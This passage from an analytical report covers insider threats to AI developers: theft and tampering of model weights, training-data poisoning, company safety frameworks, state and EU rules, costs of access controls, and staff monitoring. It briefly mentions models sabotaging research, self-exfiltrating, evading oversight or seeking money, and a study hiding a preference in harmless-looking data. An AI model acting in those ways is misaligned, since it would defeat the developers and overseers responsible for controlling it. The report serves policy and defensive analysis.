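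Photographing a screen is too slow a way to steal a large model. If each photograph captured 5,000 characters, a terabyte would take 200 million photographs, or about 2,700 years at 200 a day. But a password, a system prompt or the settings of a data filter would fit in a few photographs. The Coinbase case is most relevant to the contractors who write and label training data, because they have to see confidential material and often work for an outside firm. A limit on how many records one person can open in a day would have protected Coinbase better than an egress limit, and it would also suit labelling contractors.

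### What the record leaves out

Fourteen cases is a small sample, and several of them, including those at xAI, ByteDance and Microsoft, rest largely on the accounts of interested parties. Official inquiries and courts provide better evidence, but Ding's is the only one of the AI cases that has gone through a full trial.

Foiled attempts rarely appear in the record. A company that turns down a suspicious request for access has nothing to announce, and may not realise that it has prevented a theft. Suppose 100 people try to steal from AI developers and the controls stop 90 of them. If one foiled attempt and five of the ten thefts become public, a reader would conclude that the controls stop one attempt in six, when they stop nine in ten. These numbers are invented, but the record surely understates how often controls prevent theft. The "poor" grades for prevention are therefore less certain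 than the "good" grades for identifying culprits.

The same bias affects the finding that outsiders notice most incidents. When a security team catches an insider, the company can deal with it quietly, but a reporter or security researcher who finds the problem will publish it. In a 2010 survey that CERT ran with the Secret Service and two other partners, organisations said they had handled 72 per cent of insider incidents internally, without the police or legal action. CERT's own cases came to light differently, since police or prosecutors knew about nearly all the sabotage, but people outside the security staff had still detected most of them. The finding therefore probably holds, although ten out of 12 is likely to be too high for AI developers.

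Unnoticed thefts bias the record in the opposite direction, making the controls look better than they are. The recent cases are on record because they surfaced quickly, within days at OpenAI and within weeks for Mythos. If every theft took as long to discover as Ding's, nobody in December 2026 would yet know about anything stolen since May 2025.

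## What do developers and laws now require, and what does it cost?

Outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's controls, so they rely mostly on the company's written promises. Large AI companies make these promises in safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will manage severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, traces the practice to September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Most of these commitments were still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues surveyed them, but California, New York and the European Union have begun to write parts of them into law.

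### Anthropic's changing promise about insiders

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to protect a model's weights against theft by most attackers once the model needed a standard called ASL-3. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, quotes the list of attackers, which includes hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, and the company's own employees. For employees, though, Anthropic promised to deal only with "basic insider risk".

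Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model under it. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone working for a state. The standard therefore no longer covered a skilled engineer stealing the weights alone. People on LessWrong also disputed how the standard applied to staff at cloud companies, who can physically reach the machines that hold the weights.

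The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. Anthropic was mainly worried that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. For models that do AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the model itself. This reasoning is fair but incomplete, because it covers only insiders who steal, and an employee can plant a backdoor without stealing anything.

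By February 2026 Anthropic was giving a different reason for keeping sophisticated insiders out of scope. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* quotes Anthropic's risk report from that month, in which the company wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons may be true, but a company is in a much better position if it doesn't need a defence than if it can't yet build one.

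The July 2026 policy's recommendations for the industry are far more ambitious. When AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to make a strong case that even a malicious insider with the most access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. That case has to cover unauthorised changes to models as well as theft, and the restrictions should apply to staff "up to and including the company's CEO". For outside attackers, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4.

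Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to meet them while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It does promise to delay its own models if it clearly has the lead, or if its competitors all have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. The original policy covered less of the insider problem but required the company to do more about it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

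Anthropic also publishes a list of goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal covers tampering as well as theft: to prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. In an October update, Anthropic (2026) reported a working prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun signing all model output that moves between its internal systems. So far the signatures have revealed one fault, which was rare and harmless.

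In the same update, Anthropic said it no longer routinely runs an automated check on its training data. The check reviewed a sample of post-training data for conflicts with the company's constitution, the published document that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic dropped it as a routine step because it had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a sensible use of staff time if the data was clean, but Phantom Transfer, the experiment that hid a preference in harmless-looking text, showed that a reviewer can read poisoned data and find nothing wrong.

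### What the other developers promise

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* quotes OpenAI's April 2025 framework as calling for safeguards that can withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)". This wording covers insiders but doesn't specify how capable an insider OpenAI expects to stop.

In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. None of these levels covers tampering, and SL2 doesn't cover insiders either.

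Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks dealt mainly with theft. Meta called for protecting its most dangerous models against hacking and exfiltration, but in the most extreme cases only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI aimed to stop motivated non-state attackers from stealing its model. xAI's best-known failures, the two unapproved edits to Grok's prompt, involved tampering.

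A company also needs staff to carry out its promises. In 2025, OpenAI dismissed some members of the team that guards against insider threats, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, which cites an article in The Information. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals and said it was adapting to a wider range of threats as it grew. Zafar does not say how many people left or whether OpenAI replaced them. The dismissals are a reason to ask OpenAI about its insider programme, but weak evidence that the programme got worse.

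### A median grade of 18 per cent

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed outside grading of these documents. It scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

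Scores were especially low for independent oversight. Seven of the 12 companies got zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing big decisions like pausing development. This wording makes it very hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken a promise.

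The grades cover how companies manage catastrophic risk in general, and security is only one part of that. They are also based on what companies wrote down, so a developer with excellent security and a short document would score badly. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score of 34 per cent may no longer apply.

### Who checks?

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of its own risks is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, normally receive the report after the decision. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as risky. This arrangement is awkward because Anthropic thinks security controls should bind its chief executive.

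Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The Trust can also demand a review at any time, but it had not done so by August 2026, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). About once a year, another firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether they worked.

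Self-reporting can still reveal embarrassing facts. According to Constantin, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also revised its February verdict for the worse. The disabled filters were a failure of access control in a broad sense, because contractors had a less restricted model than the company intended. The public learned of the failure only because Anthropic chose to report it.

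METR reviewed the part of that report on misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers expect better terms in future because Anthropic has since promised independent evaluators deeper access. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can find gaps in its argument but can't count the accounts that can read the weights.

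### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". In principle, this wording covers insiders, since an employee who secretly retrains a model is an internal party making an unauthorised modification. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text.

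But the clause mentions only weights. Poisoning the training data would change the weights indirectly, which a court might or might not treat as a modification, and editing the system prompt would not change them at all. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* also notes that neither law sets a minimum standard. A developer has to describe its security and do what it described, however unambitious that is.

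Both states also ask how a developer handles risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to protect against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". The word "including" suggests that the code also covers human insiders, though it explicitly mentions sabotage only by models. Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office, which gives the regulator much more to check than a public summary would. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

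| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds | Large developers | Large developers, from January 2027 | Companies that sign |
| Insiders who change weights | Named | Substantially the same text | Covered by "insider threats" |
| Incident reports go to | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
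| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

California's reporting deadlines matter less than its definition of an incident. SB 53 counts the theft of weights, or an unauthorised change to them, only if it results in death or injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the 14 cases compared earlier, so that clause would probably not have required a report on any of them. A developer that found a backdoor in its own model before release could remove it without telling anyone, unless another part of the definition applied. The EU code is stricter because a serious breach that lets weights out must be reported within five days, even if nobody has been harmed.

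Politicians have asked developers for more information. In August 2026 the American congressman Greg Casar led a demand that Anthropic explain several security incidents involving its models. His office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered some questions. A letter from one congressman can embarrass a company but can't compel it to answer. Among other things, Casar wanted to know whether three incidents that Anthropic found in a review of 141,006 runs were the only ones, and how close one model came to obtaining money.

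The penalties in California are small for companies of this size. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of developing a leading model. They also note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to promise less, since exact promises are easier to break than vague ones.

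Federal rules have dealt mainly with where weights may go. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced American models and imposed strict security conditions on anyone storing them abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The later export controls on Anthropic's strongest models are no longer in force either. Neither measure dealt with what an employee inside an American company could change.

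### How much does security slow research?

Nobody has published a good figure for the cost of these requirements. Anthropic came closest to an experiment when it built small prototype environments with extreme security and ran its usual work in them to measure the lost productivity. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the project but gives no result.

Anthropic postponed its deadline for listing the necessary parts and estimating their cost from 15 May 2026 to 30 September, to spend the effort on more ordinary security improvements. By then, early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It finished the work in September but did little on physical security. Anthropic now plans to run finished models in isolated environments soon, which suggests that isolating a finished model is easier than isolating the researchers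 who develop new ones.

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to work on safety and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks is nearly half the lead Raschka measured over the best open-weight model. Only part of the delay can be attributed to access control, because it also covered other safety work.

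Many controls are much cheaper. Checking a model's hash as it downloads takes almost no extra time. Two-person approval takes longer, but probably less time than engineers fear. Suppose 1,000 engineers each need two approvals a week, and each approval takes two people ten minutes. That comes to 667 hours a week, or about 17 full-time employees, less than 2 per cent of the workforce. These numbers are invented and leave out the time people spend waiting for an answer, which could easily exceed the time spent on the approvals. A developer could keep the waiting short by requiring approval only for exports and changes to important models.

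### Less for outsiders to see

Companies have legitimate security reasons to withhold some information, but they can also easily use security as an excuse. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers report their insider controls to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing what a company monitors would help insiders avoid detection. Keeping the details confidential seems right, but outside researchers then can't tell strong controls from weak ones and have to trust a regulator that may lack the expertise to judge.

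Without helping a thief, a developer could publish how many people can read its most important weights, whether that number rose or fell during the year, and when an outsider last checked it. Evaluators who need the model itself could use the same kind of restricted interface as the developer's own researchers. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can help embedded evaluators get deeper access and stay independent.

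Anthropic's own employees also see less than they used to. Until July 2026, the company promised to share its full risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now promises the full version to at least 200 people and a lightly redacted one to the rest. The company says it has grown and some of the material is too sensitive to share as widely. Two hundred readers are still enough to raise awkward questions, provided the company doesn't choose people because they are unlikely to speak up.

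### Watching the staff

Anthropic wants to reach an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027, in which it keeps central records of all its critical AI development and uses AI to search them for concerning behaviour by people and models. A system like this might have found Ding's uploads within days. It would also help catch tampering that leaves no visible damage.

Such a system would flag many innocent people unless it were extremely accurate. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, one of whom is stealing, and over a year its monitoring flags the thief and 1 per cent of the others. Of the 31 people flagged, 30 would be innocent. These numbers are again invented, but malicious insiders are rare in any company, so most alerts will be false. When the system flags an employee, a person should therefore check the logs quietly, and the employee should have a chance to explain before losing access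 or a job.

Monitoring could also discourage whistleblowers. Someone who copies documents to prove that a company ignored a safety problem looks much like Ding in the logs. A manager trying to find the source of a complaint could search for everyone who opened the relevant file. The best remedy is probably to let a board member or regulator open the original file when an employee points to it, so that the employee doesn't need to copy it.

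Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, including a board member if the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises not to retaliate or use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel. An anonymous channel gives little protection, however, if the monitoring system can reveal who wrote a report, so the channel needs to run on machines that the security team can't search.

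### Suspicion by nationality

The two best-known criminal cases against insiders at American AI companies involve a Chinese and a Saudi national, but they are weak evidence that managers should watch foreign employees more closely. The judge found no proof that Ding meant to help China's government, and the charge against Alfozan has yet to reach trial. In the disputed ByteDance case, both sides describe a quarrel between colleagues rather than foreign espionage. Federal prosecutors may also focus more on cases with a foreign connection, which would make such cases look more common than they are.

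Foreign intelligence services recruit people, and they may pressure employees who have family in the service's country. A company can reasonably warn those employees and offer them help. But nationality is a very bad way to identify thieves. Even if one in 300 employees from a particular country were stealing, an extraordinary rate, a company that distrusted all of them would be wrong about 299 of every 300. It would also lose engineers it could not replace. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin.

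Limits based on a person's role avoid most of this. If no one can export the weights on their own, the company doesn't have to guess which engineer a foreign government might approach. The rule also protects engineers, because there is less point in threatening someone who can't hand over the model.
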